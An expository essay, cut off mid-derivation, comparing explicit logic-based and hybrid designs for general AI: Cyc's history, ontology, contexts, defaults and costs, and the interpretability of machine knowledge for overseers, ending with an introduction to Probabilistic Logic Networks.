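# Explicit Logic and Hybrid Architectures for General AI: Feasibility and the Inspection of Machine Thought

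## The two designs and the questions that divide them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could reason, and apply what it learns in one situation to another, as well as people do. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrast it with "narrow AI", programs that do well in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. One of the oldest disagreements among AGI researchers is about how a machine should store its knowledge. Some have written knowledge out as millions of logical statements for a program to reason from. Others have combined logic with networks of numbers in which no single number means anything by itself. The difference is easiest to see with a fact small enough to store both ways.

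### One fact, stored twice

Take the fact that uncovered things get wet in rain. A logical statement is a sentence in a formal language, which has a strict grammar and a precise meaning for every connecting word. In first-order logic, a standard language of this kind, a programmer could write:

For every x: Outdoors(x) ∧ Raining ∧ ¬Covered(x) → Wet(x)

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A statement of this form is a rule. Suppose the programmer also stores the facts that the bicycle is outdoors, that it is not covered, and that it is raining. A program called an inference engine puts "bicycle" in place of x, finds all three conditions in the knowledge base (the store of statements), and adds a new statement, Wet(bicycle). This step is called an inference. If the knowledge base also contains the fact that the bicycle is metal and a rule that wet metal may rust,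 a second inference adds the statement that the bicycle may rust, which nobody typed in. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper on the Cyc project, lists "Water makes things wet" and "Wet metal may rust" among the rules of thumb that people use without noticing, and attributes the brittleness of earlier expert systems mainly to their lack of common sense.

The engine does all this by matching the shapes of symbols, without any contact with rain. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives one of the simplest examples, deriving "Socrates is short" from "Socrates is short and Socrates is ugly". In symbols, this is a step from "S & U" to "S", and it is valid whatever S and U stand for.

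The same fact can be expressed as connection weights. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly activity in one unit affects the next. For example, a single output unit might have three inputs (outdoors, raining and covered), each either 1 or 0, with weights of +1, +1 and −1. The output switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. For an uncovered bicycle out in the rain, the sum is 2, so the output comes on. If the bicycle is covered, the sum falls to 1 and the output stays off. It also stays off if the bicycle is indoors or the weather is dry. The unit agrees with the rule in all eight possible cases, but it contains only three weights and a threshold, with no statement about rain.

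A person can choose three weights by hand, but designers of larger networks mostly rely on a learning procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples. *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation* (Eliasmith and Bechtel, 2003) traces the idea back to Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958. The Perceptron was a grid of photocells wired through adjustable connections to response units, and it learned to recognise letters of the alphabet.

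The toy network is still easy to read because each input has a label. A network that works from camera images might have thousands of unlabelled units between the pixels and the answer, and "rain" would correspond to a pattern of activity across many of them. As Eliasmith and Bechtel explain, only the patterns have an interpretation, and any one unit can take part in many patterns with different meanings. This kind of processing is called subsymbolic because the units lie below the level at which meaning attaches. Knowledge is spread over many numbers, none of which has a stated meaning of its own. An engineer who changes one weight in such a network may slightly alter its responses to rain, to umbrellas and possibly to something unrelated, such as dogs, and can't tell beforehand which responses will change.

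Each form of storage has practical advantages. Because the rule contains a variable, it covers tents and violins that nobody thought to mention. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, emphasizes that a rule beginning "for every x" applies to cases far outside any set of examples. An engineer can also delete the rule and know exactly which statement has gone. Damage to a subsymbolic network tends instead to reduce accuracy somewhat across all cases, which is often the better way to fail. The network can also start from pixels, sounds or smells, a large advantage over the inference engine, which needs something else to supply the statement that it is raining.

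The rule is also strictly false, because a bicycle under a thick enough tree stays dry. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (November 2025), the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling raises the same kind of problem with Cyc, which has a rule of thumb that people love their children, though not all people do. A programmer can add exceptions, but common sense has a great many.

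### Symbolic and explicit are different notions

A representation can be symbolic without being explicit. People often treat the two terms as synonyms, which causes a good deal of confusion about transparency. Explicit representation means storing knowledge as separate statements in a formal language, each with a stated meaning that a person can read. On Spitzer's account, a symbol stands for something else, has an arbitrary relation to that thing (the word "dog" does not look like a dog), and can combine with other symbols. This definition does not require that a person be able to tell what the symbol stands for.

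Replacing the word "Wet" with "G1073" everywhere in the knowledge base shows the gap. The inference engine runs exactly as before and derives G1073(bicycle). The system is still just as symbolic, but a newcomer who opens the file can no longer tell what it records about the bicycle. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, proposed this kind of renaming as a test for programmers who had begun to fool themselves. He was criticizing programs that seemed to have some grasp of happiness because they stored a link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. The link looks much less impressive once STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, extends the test to every suggestive English name in the program at once.

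So a readable name can mislead as well as inform. *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (Rapaport, 2004) reproduces a 1982 formulation by the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith that helps explain the problem. Smith described the view that any intelligent machine must contain structures that meet two conditions. Outside observers naturally read them as an account of what the machine knows, and the same structures help to cause its behaviour, however anyone reads them. A structure can meet one condition without meeting the other. The symbol G1073 affects what the program does, but an observer cannot read it. With a well-chosen label, an observer may read a great deal that plays no part in the program's behaviour. To learn something from a knowledge base, an overseer needs statements that meet both conditions.

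Numbers can also have clear meanings, so a system can be numerical without being subsymbolic. A variable that holds the probability of rain tomorrow, currently 0.7, is numerical, and anyone can read it. The three inputs of the toy network were numerical and readable too. A system is subsymbolic when its individual numbers lack stated meanings. Eliasmith and Bechtel point out that subsymbolic models almost always use digital representations, so the term doesn't imply analogue machinery.

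A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by probabilities. Researchers generally count it among the more transparent methods, but its transparency depends on whether its nodes are labelled with concepts people recognise. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a network with hundreds of nodes that lack such labels may be no clearer than a large neural network. Researchers also differ on the exact definitions of "symbolic" and "subsymbolic", which OpenCog's designers, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, call a subtle matter in *Bridging the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Gap* (2014).

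### A scale of designs

AI systems range from fully explicit to purely neural. In a fully explicit system, all the knowledge takes the form of readable statements. The standard example is Cyc, which Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes as tens of millions of hand-written rules and the ability to draw logical inferences from them. Purely neural systems include, for example, a language model that answers a question from its weights alone, without running a program or consulting a database.

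Hybrid systems lie in between. Their thinking uses both logical statements and subsymbolic parts, which influence each other. OpenCog, for example, combines a logic for uncertain statements with, among other things, a mechanism for allocating attention that behaves somewhat like a neural network.

A system can combine a neural network with a symbolic program and still not meet the requirement of mutual influence. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher whose work Scientific American describes, used a neural network to recognise coloured objects in a scene and then a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By Mao's estimate, a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. The combined system needed a tenth as many, and with a hundredth as many it still reached 92%. As described, though, information flows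 only from the recogniser to the reasoner. Goertzel (2011), in *A Novel Strategy for Hybridizing Subsymbolic and Symbolic Learning and Representation*, argues that simple piping between components is probably inadequate for general intelligence, partly because it gives the abstract reasoner's conclusions no way to bias judgments inside the perceptual network. He proposed a tighter coupling, but most of it was unbuilt when he wrote.

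As of December 2026 the most capable AI systems are large language models, which belong to neither of the two designs. They are neural networks that developers train on vast quantities of text to predict the next word or word-fragment. They take in and produce words, but d'Avila Garcez is right that this does not make the processing in between symbolic. These models now routinely write and run programs, and they write mathematical proofs in formal languages that a separate program checks step by step. D'Avila Garcez counts a language model combined with such symbol manipulation as neurosymbolic, the current label for mixtures of neural and symbolic methods. Progress has been quick. In 2023 Gary Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, reported on asking GPT-3, an early language model, to translate an English question into Cyc's formal language. The output looked right at first glance, but it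 made a date the thing that was touching a blue object. In 2025 most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who answered a survey said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, though they answered before a year of rapid advances. Whether or not they are right, the formal tools leave the model's own knowledge in its weights, so a reader can follow a checked proof line by line and still have no idea why the model tried that approach.

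### Feasibility and transparency

Two questions divide the designs. One is whether a fully explicit system could become generally intelligent with feasible computation, meaning hardware and time that someone could supply. The other is what each design lets a human overseer see.

The question about computation is what is feasible with limited memory and time. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is any physical device that builds and transforms structures of symbols. Part of the case for the proposal, as Eliasmith and Bechtel recount it, was that such a system can compute anything computable. But that assumes unlimited memory and time, and neural networks are universal computers in the same sense, so universality cannot separate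 the designs. The practical worry is the number of possibilities a system might have to search. Scientific American puts the number of positions in the tree of possible moves in Go at about 10^170, far too many for any machine to search. Go has a small board and few rules, whereas a knowledge base about everyday life has no such limits on which facts might be relevant to which others.

MIRI's survey summarises the common view that logic-based systems are typically easier to inspect than statistical ones. Small cases support this view. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the simplified example of an aircraft autopilot with rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it", which anyone can read and object to. But MIRI suggests that a Bayesian network of 100,000 nodes might be easier to question than a set of 100,000 rules, since a user can at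 least obtain the network's estimate on a given topic.

These are separate questions, because a system can have either property without the other. The human brain is generally intelligent and runs on a modest amount of energy, but it remains mostly a black box to the people who study it. The autopilot's rules are plain to everyone and will never amount to general intelligence. Still, the two properties have often been hard to combine. The survey quotes a 2009 study by Nusser, who found that methods with high predictive performance were usually hard to interpret and that the readable ones were usually limited in performance. That finding describes the methods people had built by then and doesn't show that every design must trade one property for the other.

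Even if someone built a generally intelligent Cyc on affordable hardware, its overseers would still have to find out whether they could follow conclusions that drew on thousands of rules at once, and whether the system used names such as "Wet" in the way its readers understood them. If the fully explicit route proved too expensive, hybrid systems would still contain readable statements, and it would still matter how much of the system's behaviour those statements explained.

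## Cyc: knowledge written out as logic

Doug Lenat left a professorship at Stanford in 1984 to write down common sense, one logical statement at a time. The result, Cyc, is named after "encyclopedia", but it mostly contains knowledge an encyclopedia would leave out. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives some examples: people have to be awake to eat, nobody remembers events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The software designer Stephen Wolfram, who knew Lenat, calls the method a classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised, except that computers now store the statements and look for the inferences (*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, 2023).

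### The ontology

A statement about dogs needs a term for dogs, and the ontology is the catalogue of such terms and the relations between them. Cycorp's *Technology Overview*, a brochure from the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, puts the catalogue at about 1.5 million general concepts. Some terms name individuals (PabloPicasso), and others name kinds (OakTree) or relations (motherOf). Two relations organize the catalogue. The statement (isa Fido Dog) places an individual in a kind, and (genls Dog Mammal) places one kind inside a broader one. Whatever the knowledge base contains about mammals then applies to dogs, and so to Fido, without being entered again. Ontologists can also build new terms from existing ones. For example, (LiquidFn Nitrogen) combines two existing terms to name liquid nitrogen, which has no entry of its own.

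The people who write Cyc's facts are mostly philosophy PhDs, and they try to state each fact as generally as they can while it still usually holds. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe an ontologist who writes that different horses don't share a leg. A better version is that different physical objects don't share physical parts. Extending the rule beyond parts would be a mistake, since different objects often share an owner or a country of origin.

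One general rule can replace a great many specific ones. Cyc would need on the order of a hundred million rules to state separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's ontologists instead used the biologists' classification and added one rule that assumes two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

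Ontologists find facts to add to Cyc by taking ordinary text and asking what the writer expected readers to fill in. If a horse enters a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", "its" refers to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs, so the ontologists add both facts to the knowledge base.

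Statements that are harmless individually can still cause problems when combined. In a comment on Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a reader recalls a case that Lenat described in a documentary from the early 1990s. The knowledge base treated an electric shaver in someone's hand as in some sense part of that person, but it also contained the statement that people have no electrical parts. The program therefore generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

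### CycL, and why first-order logic was not enough

Cyc started out with frames, which are forms with labelled slots, rather than a full logical language (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985, *CYC*). The frame for coke, the fuel, had "gray" in its colour slot and "high" in its hardness slot. A frame is in effect a set of three-part statements such as (coke, colour, gray), and a modern knowledge graph has much the same structure. Many facts don't fit into three parts. By 1995 Lenat had a list of the ones that had caused trouble, including "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three cities, and anything about what somebody believes or wants.

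First-order logic removes some of these limits. It allows relations among any number of things, and it can distinguish the meanings of sentences that look alike in English. "Every Swede has a king" means that all Swedes have the same king, but "Every Swede has a mother" doesn't mean that they all have the same mother. A logician marks the difference by the order of "there is" and "for every".

A variable in first-order logic can only stand for a thing, such as a person or a bicycle. CycL, which the team had adopted by the late 1980s, is a higher-order logic because its variables can also stand for relations and whole statements. A user can therefore ask how two people are connected without naming the relation, and an ontologist can record that a novice entered a certain rule.

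Reports of belief need one statement inside another. Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example "Casey believes that Lara had coffee with breakfast." In ordinary logic, two names for the same thing are interchangeable, but in a report of belief they may not be. If Lara is the new manager and Lara had coffee, then the new manager had coffee. But Casey can believe that Lara had coffee without believing that the new manager did.

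Cycorp holds that CycL can express anything a person can say in English. Even if that is right, CycL would share English's gaps. Lenat and Marcus concede that English may be unable to convey what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Inference in a language as expressive as CycL is also slow.

### Contexts

Very few statements hold everywhere. People can usually see each other's noses, for example, but not in total darkness. Lenat's team at first dealt with this by wording each statement to depend on its context as little as possible and putting them all in one pool. Later they assigned every statement to one or more explicit contexts, which Cyc's designers call microtheories. The statements in a microtheory share the same background assumptions, so nobody has to repeat those assumptions in each statement. The microtheory for normal physical conditions contains "Fluorine is a gas",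 which is true at the temperatures and pressures found on the Earth's surface today.

Microtheories also let the knowledge base contain contradictions safely. In classical logic, every statement follows from a single contradiction. Cycorp requires consistency only inside each microtheory. In the microtheory for *The Simpsons*, Bart is a fourth-grade boy, and in the one for real-world data he is a cartoon character. Two experts who disagree can each have a microtheory, and the engine can report what each would advise and why. When a line of reasoning reaches a distant context and runs into a contradiction, the engine stops pursuing it in that direction.

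Contexts are terms in the ontology, so ontologists can write statements about them. For instance, the context for Canadian professional hockey falls under those for hockey and for Canadian sports. Lenat mentioned hundreds of long-lived contexts in 1995, and he and Marcus counted about 10,000 named ones in 2023. Moving statements between contexts is hard, because anyone who imports a statement must also include any assumptions from the original context that the new one doesn't share. The rule about noses, for example, must include the condition that there is enough light.

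### Defaults and arguments

Even within its context, almost every statement in Cyc is true only by default, which means that it holds unless something overrides it. Cycorp's example is that dogs have four legs:

(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)

The knowledge base can record that a particular dog has three legs and still keep the general statement that dogs have four. Only a small share of its statements, such as the sums of whole numbers, hold without exception.

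Another approach is to give each statement a probability. The Cyc team originally attached a number to every statement, but Lenat gave several reasons for dropping them. Nobody really knows the numbers. It is very likely that a person's nose is visible and their heart is not, but a figure like 0.99982 would be invented. Any two numbers can also be compared, so an invented fifth decimal place can decide which of two rules takes precedence. When dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the effects become unmanageable. Cyc therefore uses numbers only where statistics exist. Elsewhere, an ontologist can write that one statement is less likely than another.

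Since rules have exceptions, the engine often finds arguments for and against the same answer. It collects all the arguments it can find and then applies further rules about which to prefer. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred lives in Vitoria, a city in the Basque Country. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does. But in the example most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, and the engine prefers this argument because it is more specific. If there are strong arguments on both sides and no way to rank them, the engine accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

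### A derivation and its defeat

The example of the bicycle in the rain shows how these pieces work together. Suppose the knowledge base contains these five statements, written in simplified CycL. The relation comes first in each statement, and variables start with a question mark.

1. (isa Bike1 Bicycle)
2. (genls Bicycle MetalThing)
3. (leftInRain Bike1)
4. (implies (leftInRain ?x) (wet ?x))
5. (implies (and (isa ?x MetalThing) (wet ?x)) (rusts ?x))

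Statements 2, 4 and 5 are defaults. A user asks whether the bicycle will rust, and the engine needs three steps:

- From 1 and 2 it derives (isa Bike1 MetalThing).
- From 3 and 4 it derives (wet Bike1).
- From these two results and 5 it derives (rusts Bike1).

There is no argument on the other side, so the answer is yes.

The owner then mentions that the bicycle is aluminium, and the user adds (isa Bike1 AluminiumThing). Suppose the knowledge base already contained two general statements about aluminium, which had no bearing on the question until now:

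- (genls AluminiumThing MetalThing)
- (implies (and (isa ?x AluminiumThing) (wet ?x)) (not (rusts ?x)))

The engine can now build an argument against rust, since the bicycle is aluminium and wet. The old argument is still there, with all its steps intact. But every aluminium thing is a metal thing and not the other way round, so the new argument rests on more specific grounds and wins. The answer changes to no, although nobody has deleted or edited anything. (The steel chain would still rust, which is a job for another exception.)

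Ordinary first-order logic cannot do this, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. The two results about rust would contradict each other.

The effect would have been weaker if the user had instead reported that the bicycle was under a cover. An exception to statement 4 could then have blocked the second step and therefore the third, leaving the engine with no argument that the bicycle rusts and none that it doesn't. Lenat and Marcus carefully distinguish failing to conclude something from concluding that it is false.

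Lenat and Marcus also acknowledge that a long chain of steps can end in an error when each step is only usually true. They report that Cyc often produces arguments of about a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37% of the time. Because most of Cyc's defaults have no numbers attached, the engine has no general way to calculate how much confidence should fall over the chain.

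### The readable form and the working form

Everything described so far is in the form that people write and read, which Cyc's designers call the epistemological level. They keep it separate from a heuristic level, which stores the same content again in forms suited to fast computation. This lets ontologists concentrate on what is true and programmers on how to reach conclusions quickly.

In principle, a general theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of logic to any statements, could work directly on CycL. Cyc had one, but it was far too slow. Lenat recalls that Cyc had used it as a last resort on more than a million queries in a row, and it had timed out on every one. Around 2013 the team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

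More than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules do the work instead, up from 20 in 1989. Each deals with one kind of problem and can store what it needs in its own way. One module handles transitive relations, such as being located in something. A theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links to work out from the basic statements that Austin is in the Milky Way. The module stores every such connection in advance and looks up the answer in one step. It can instantly do steps like the first one in the bicycle derivation. Other modules are much narrower. One applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations.

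Inference control is the choice of which inference to try next. When a question comes in, every module that could help becomes available. One or two of them work on the problem for a while, then request help with any smaller problems that remain. Cycorp estimates that the engine spends 90% of its time on this process, 9% on rules for deciding whether to change tactics (for instance, by trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it), and 1% on rules about overall strategy. The engine stops working on a question when the allowed time runs out.

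Lenat acknowledged in 1995 that the team had given up completeness in this arrangement, so the engine can miss conclusions that follow from the knowledge base. When Cyc finds no answer, a user cannot tell whether the knowledge is missing or the modules failed to connect it.

The modules are handmade too. When a new application runs too slowly, the team shows Cyc's reasoning steps to human experts, asks how they avoid so much work, and often turns their answer into a new module. So although Cyc's knowledge of the world is written as readable statements, much of what lets Cyc use it quickly is program code.

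### Why Lenat began, and the first estimate

Lenat was already well known for two programs, AM and Eurisko. AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko also searched for new rules of thumb to guide its own search. Both made a series of discoveries and then stopped finding new ones. In the WIRED interview *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that the same problem, a lack of common sense, was holding back almost every branch of artificial intelligence. When people's specialist knowledge fails them, they fall back on more general knowledge or on an analogy, which programs of the time could not do. A doctor who is stuck, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy army and try to contain it.

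Letting a program learn from books would have been much less work, but Lenat thought this was circular. To understand "The box is in the pen", a reader must already know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens. He argued that statistics about which words occur together would not resolve such ambiguities. He expected that people would have to write the first million or so statements by hand, and that after this "priming of the pump" the program could read the rest for itself. By his own account, he and Mary Shepherd knew at the start that they had little chance of success, but they saw no alternative.

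Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd gave the first estimate of effort in a paper dated 1985 but often cited as 1986. They proposed to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, together with the common sense needed to understand it. At one paragraph per person per day, they estimated the work at about 150 person-years. They would encode about 400 articles themselves, one of each type, and a staff of 10 to 50 would then copy and adapt these for the rest. They expected the project to take roughly a decade.

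The researchers also described what failure would look like. At the time, each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. They guessed that after a few thousand articles, this would level off at about one new concept for every ten articles. If it didn't, the knowledge base might keep growing rapidly.

### Size and cost

The project soon turned from the encyclopedia's text to what Lenat called the white space, the knowledge that writers assume their readers have. The later figures therefore measure a different and larger job than the one in the estimate. Some come from Lenat and Cycorp, and one from the WIRED profile *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). The most critical accounting is in Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a long history on the blog Yuxi on the Wired that was circulating by April 2025. Liu collected every public number about the project and added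 up the statements, the labour and the money.

| Year | Source | Size | Effort or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Lenat and colleagues | 30,000 encyclopedia articles (planned) | About 150 person-years (planned) |
| 1995 | Lenat | About 100,000 concepts and 1 million hand-written statements | About 100 person-years |
| 2016 | *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* | 15 million rules | Three decades of work |
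| 2021 | Cycorp | About 1.5 million concepts and more than 25 million rules and assertions | More than 2,000 scientist-years and a "quarter-billion-dollar" effort |
| 2023 | Lenat and Marcus | Tens of millions of hand-written assertions | 2,000 person-years |
| 2025 | Liu | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars |

The counts are not quite comparable. Lenat's count of a million excludes millions more statements that the program had inferred and stored. Cycorp's total includes both general rules and other assertions, though Lenat and Marcus maintain that almost all of the hand-written assertions are general rules of thumb. The two cost figures work out to $100,000 and $125,000 per person-year, so either is believable.

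Lenat considered the exact number of statements a misleading measure, since one good rule can replace a million poor ones. The rate of entry is more informative, because the theory of the primed pump predicts that it will climb steeply as the knowledge base grows. In 1995 the team had averaged about 10,000 statements per person-year. Cycorp's 2021 figures give an average of about 12,500, which is little improvement after a quarter of a century. Liu does find that the cost of a statement fell sevenfold after 2015. The theory may explain this fall, but Liu also suggests that the rules of a client's business are easier to write down than common sense is.

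The ontology grew about fifteenfold between 1995 and 2021. Nobody has published the count of new concepts per article that the 1985 paper proposed tracking, but growth on that scale does not look like the levelling off its authors hoped for.

### Learning by reading

In 1995 Lenat believed that Cyc was close to being able to learn from text, and his hopes for the following ten years were "very high". By 2001, according to Liu's history, he expected internet volunteers to take over much of the data entry. He predicted that the knowledge base would reach 100 million statements by 2007, which he thought was about what a typical person knows. By about 2011 Cyc would have learned, through reading and conversation, everything that humanity collectively knows, and would go on to run its own experiments.

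In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc, meaning that most of what remained to be added belonged to particular specialities, such as finance or oncology. Cyc still could not read. Cycorp's 2021 brochure subtitles its chapter on understanding natural language "The Next Frontier". In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc's command of language was often not good enough, and that a person still checked each statement before it was added. Cycorp's FAQ describes hand-crafting by an ontologist as the method for most projects, especially in their early stages. Software tools and links to outside databases have made the work easier but have never fully automated it.

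The original argument for building Cyc has also proved partly wrong. Lenat was right that reading requires a great deal of background knowledge, but he was wrong to think that a program could not learn it from text. Language models trained on text, with no hand-written knowledge base, now routinely resolve ambiguities like the one about boxes and pens.

### What people have used it for

Cyc has nonetheless found paying customers for decades. Cycorp lists an oil company that used it to monitor production and warn engineers of trouble, a hospital group that used it to predict staffing needs, and an investment bank that used it to check compliance with regulations. WIRED's 2016 profile reports that Goldman Sachs had used it to monitor the inner workings of its technology. Liu estimates that the military and intelligence services provided about half of Cyc's funding before 2010.

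The best-documented use of Cyc is at the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped researchers find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review gives the sample request "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). Cyc turns such requests into database queries, which sometimes requires common sense. For example, a researcher might ask for patients who had appendectomies in 2016 and 2017. The knowledge base contains the rule that a part removed from an object generally can't be removed again, so the request must mean patients who had an appendectomy in either year.

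In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for chains of causes that might explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and about ten further steps to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. This is closer to what Lenat had in mind than a database query is. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many such predictions turned out to be right.

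Cycorp also says that typically more than 95% of the knowledge behind an answer had been in Cyc for years, about ten years on average. If that is accurate, specialised applications do use the general knowledge base, but it doesn't show that a conventional system would have done worse. Liu believes that all the known commercial uses rely on standard methods for expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, much like services from Oracle or IBM, and that there is no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave it any competitive advantage.

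### Verdicts

Outsiders have long complained that they cannot tell how good Cyc is. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, reviewed research on common sense for *Communications of the ACM* in 2015. They found that several organisations had evaluated Cyc privately, but nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its contents or abilities. Davis and Marcus also could not establish how much of the system dealt with common sense and how much with specialised subjects such as medical records.

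In 2016 Davis reported that the field on the whole regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that this opinion was common even among specialists in knowledge representation. He suggested that Cycorp pick any task it liked and show Cyc excelling at it.

Liu was blunter in a 2025 essay, concluding that Cyc "has failed to reach intellectual maturity" and may never do so. The essay is an obituary for what Liu calls the greatest monument to logical AI. Liu partly blames Cycorp's secrecy and insularity. Much of the public documentation disappeared from the web between 2014 and 2016, as the company was turning to commercial work.

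The fullest defence of Cyc is the paper Lenat wrote with Marcus in 2023. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI would need, including explanation, analogy and the handling of exceptions, and argue that Cycorp has developed engineering solutions for managing each of them. They say that other symbolic systems gained speed by restricting what their languages could express, whereas Cyc's developers kept an expressive language and found ways to make it fast enough. They also say that Cyc is mature enough for practical use, and its list of clients supports this. But the paper relies on descriptions and worked examples, and gives no test scores or error rates. Marcus had helped to point out the same gap in 2015.

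Liu is right that Cyc failed to achieve Lenat's original aim. It did not learn by reading, and there is no public evidence that it approached general intelligence. It is less clear whether this counts against explicit logic in general, because Cyc tested only one team's choices, and outsiders have seen too little to say which of them were mistakes.

In 2026 Cyc is a specialised commercial product for industries such as health care, energy and finance, where clients want answers they can audit. Cycorp no longer presents logic alone as the way to general intelligence. In its FAQ, the company says it expects a solution to need machine learning as well, and Lenat and Marcus proposed joining Cyc to a language model. But Cycorp discontinued OpenCyc, the free edition, in 2017, and the edition for researchers closed in 2019, so nobody outside the company can easily test what the full knowledge base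 would add to a current model.

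## Uncertain logic: reasoning with degrees of belief

Lenat dropped the numbers from Cyc's statements because nobody really knew what they should be. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the uncertain logic of OpenCog and its successors, keeps a number on each statement and adds a second to record how much evidence supports the first. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) gives rules for calculating a conclusion's numbers from those of its premises. A PLN engine can therefore estimate how much less to trust a conclusion at the end of a long chain of doubtful steps, which Cyc has no general way to do.

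### Strength and confidence

A simple PLN statement looks like this:

Subset Bicycle SteelThing <0.8, 0.5>

The statement relates two terms, and the pair of numbers in angle brackets is its truth value. The first number, strength, is a probability, here meaning that about 80% of bicycles are steel. The second number, confidence, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much evidence supports the strength. At confidence 1 the system is certain of the probability, and at confidence 0 the strength is meaningless. Terms have strengths too. The strength of SteelThing is the probability that a randomly chosen object is steel, which depends on the context and is much higher in a scrapyard than in a bakery.

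Confidence comes from a count of observations, N:

confidence = N / (N + k)

The designer can adjust the constant k. With k = 10, a system that has seen 10 bicycles, 8 of them steel, gives the statement "bicycles are steel" a strength of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5. After 1,000 bicycles, 800 of them steel, the strength is the same but the confidence is 0.99. With a smaller k, confidence rises after fewer observations.

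The pair can also represent a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of the true probability is. *Probabilistic Logic Networks for Temporal and Procedural Reasoning* interprets every truth value this way. The curve's two parameters are the numbers of observations for and against, usually with 0.5 added to each. For 8 bicycles out of 10, the curve has a standard deviation of about 0.12, and for 800 out of 1,000 it narrows to about 0.013. PLN also has a richer kind of truth value that gives an interval and the probability that the estimate will fall inside it after a set number of further observations.

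### Merging two bodies of evidence

When two sources give different truth values for the same statement, the revision rule merges them. In its simplest form it averages the strengths, weighting each one by its count:

s = (N₁s₁ + N₂s₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

Suppose one survey found that 8 of 10 bicycles were steel and another found 18 of 30. The merged strength is 26/40, or 0.65. With k = 10, the surveys had confidences of 0.5 and 0.75. If they covered different bicycles, the merged count is 40 and the confidence rises to 0.8. If the larger survey already included every bicycle in the smaller one, the engine can subtract the overlap and leave the count at 30. (The simple formula would still give a strength of 0.65, although the right figure would then be 0.6.)

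Sometimes the engine shouldn't average conflicting reports. Goertzel and colleagues imagine two explorers reporting from Mars, one certain that Martians are very short and the other certain that they aren't. If the explorers met different Martians, an average is reasonable. If they met the same ones, at least one explorer is mistaken, and a strength of 0.5 is probably wrong for all of those Martians.

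The engine should also avoid merging a statement with a conclusion derived from it, because this counts the same evidence twice. In one of the book's examples, the system initially estimates that between 70% and 90% of Americans are human. One loop of circular reasoning lowers this estimate to between 58% and 71%. To prevent such loops, PLN can attach a trail to each statement, listing the terms and statements that influenced its truth value.

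### The deduction rule

Suppose a scrapyard holds 1,000 objects. Write A for bicycles, B for steel objects and C for rusty objects. The knowledge base contains four strengths:

- s_AB = 0.8, the share of bicycles that are steel
- s_BC = 0.9, the share of steel objects that are rusty
- s_B = 0.2, the share of all objects that are steel
- s_C = 0.3, the share of all objects that are rusty

Nobody has checked how many of the bicycles are rusty, so the engine has to estimate s_AC. The law of total probability splits the question into two cases, steel bicycles and other bicycles:

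P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|A and not B)

P(C|A) means the probability of C given A. The equation is always true, but the knowledge base doesn't include how often steel or non-steel bicycles rust. PLN therefore assumes that, once we know whether an object is steel, whether it is a bicycle is independent of whether it rusts. Under this assumption, steel bicycles rust at the same rate as steel objects in general, s_BC, and non-steel bicycles rust at the same rate as non-steel objects in general.

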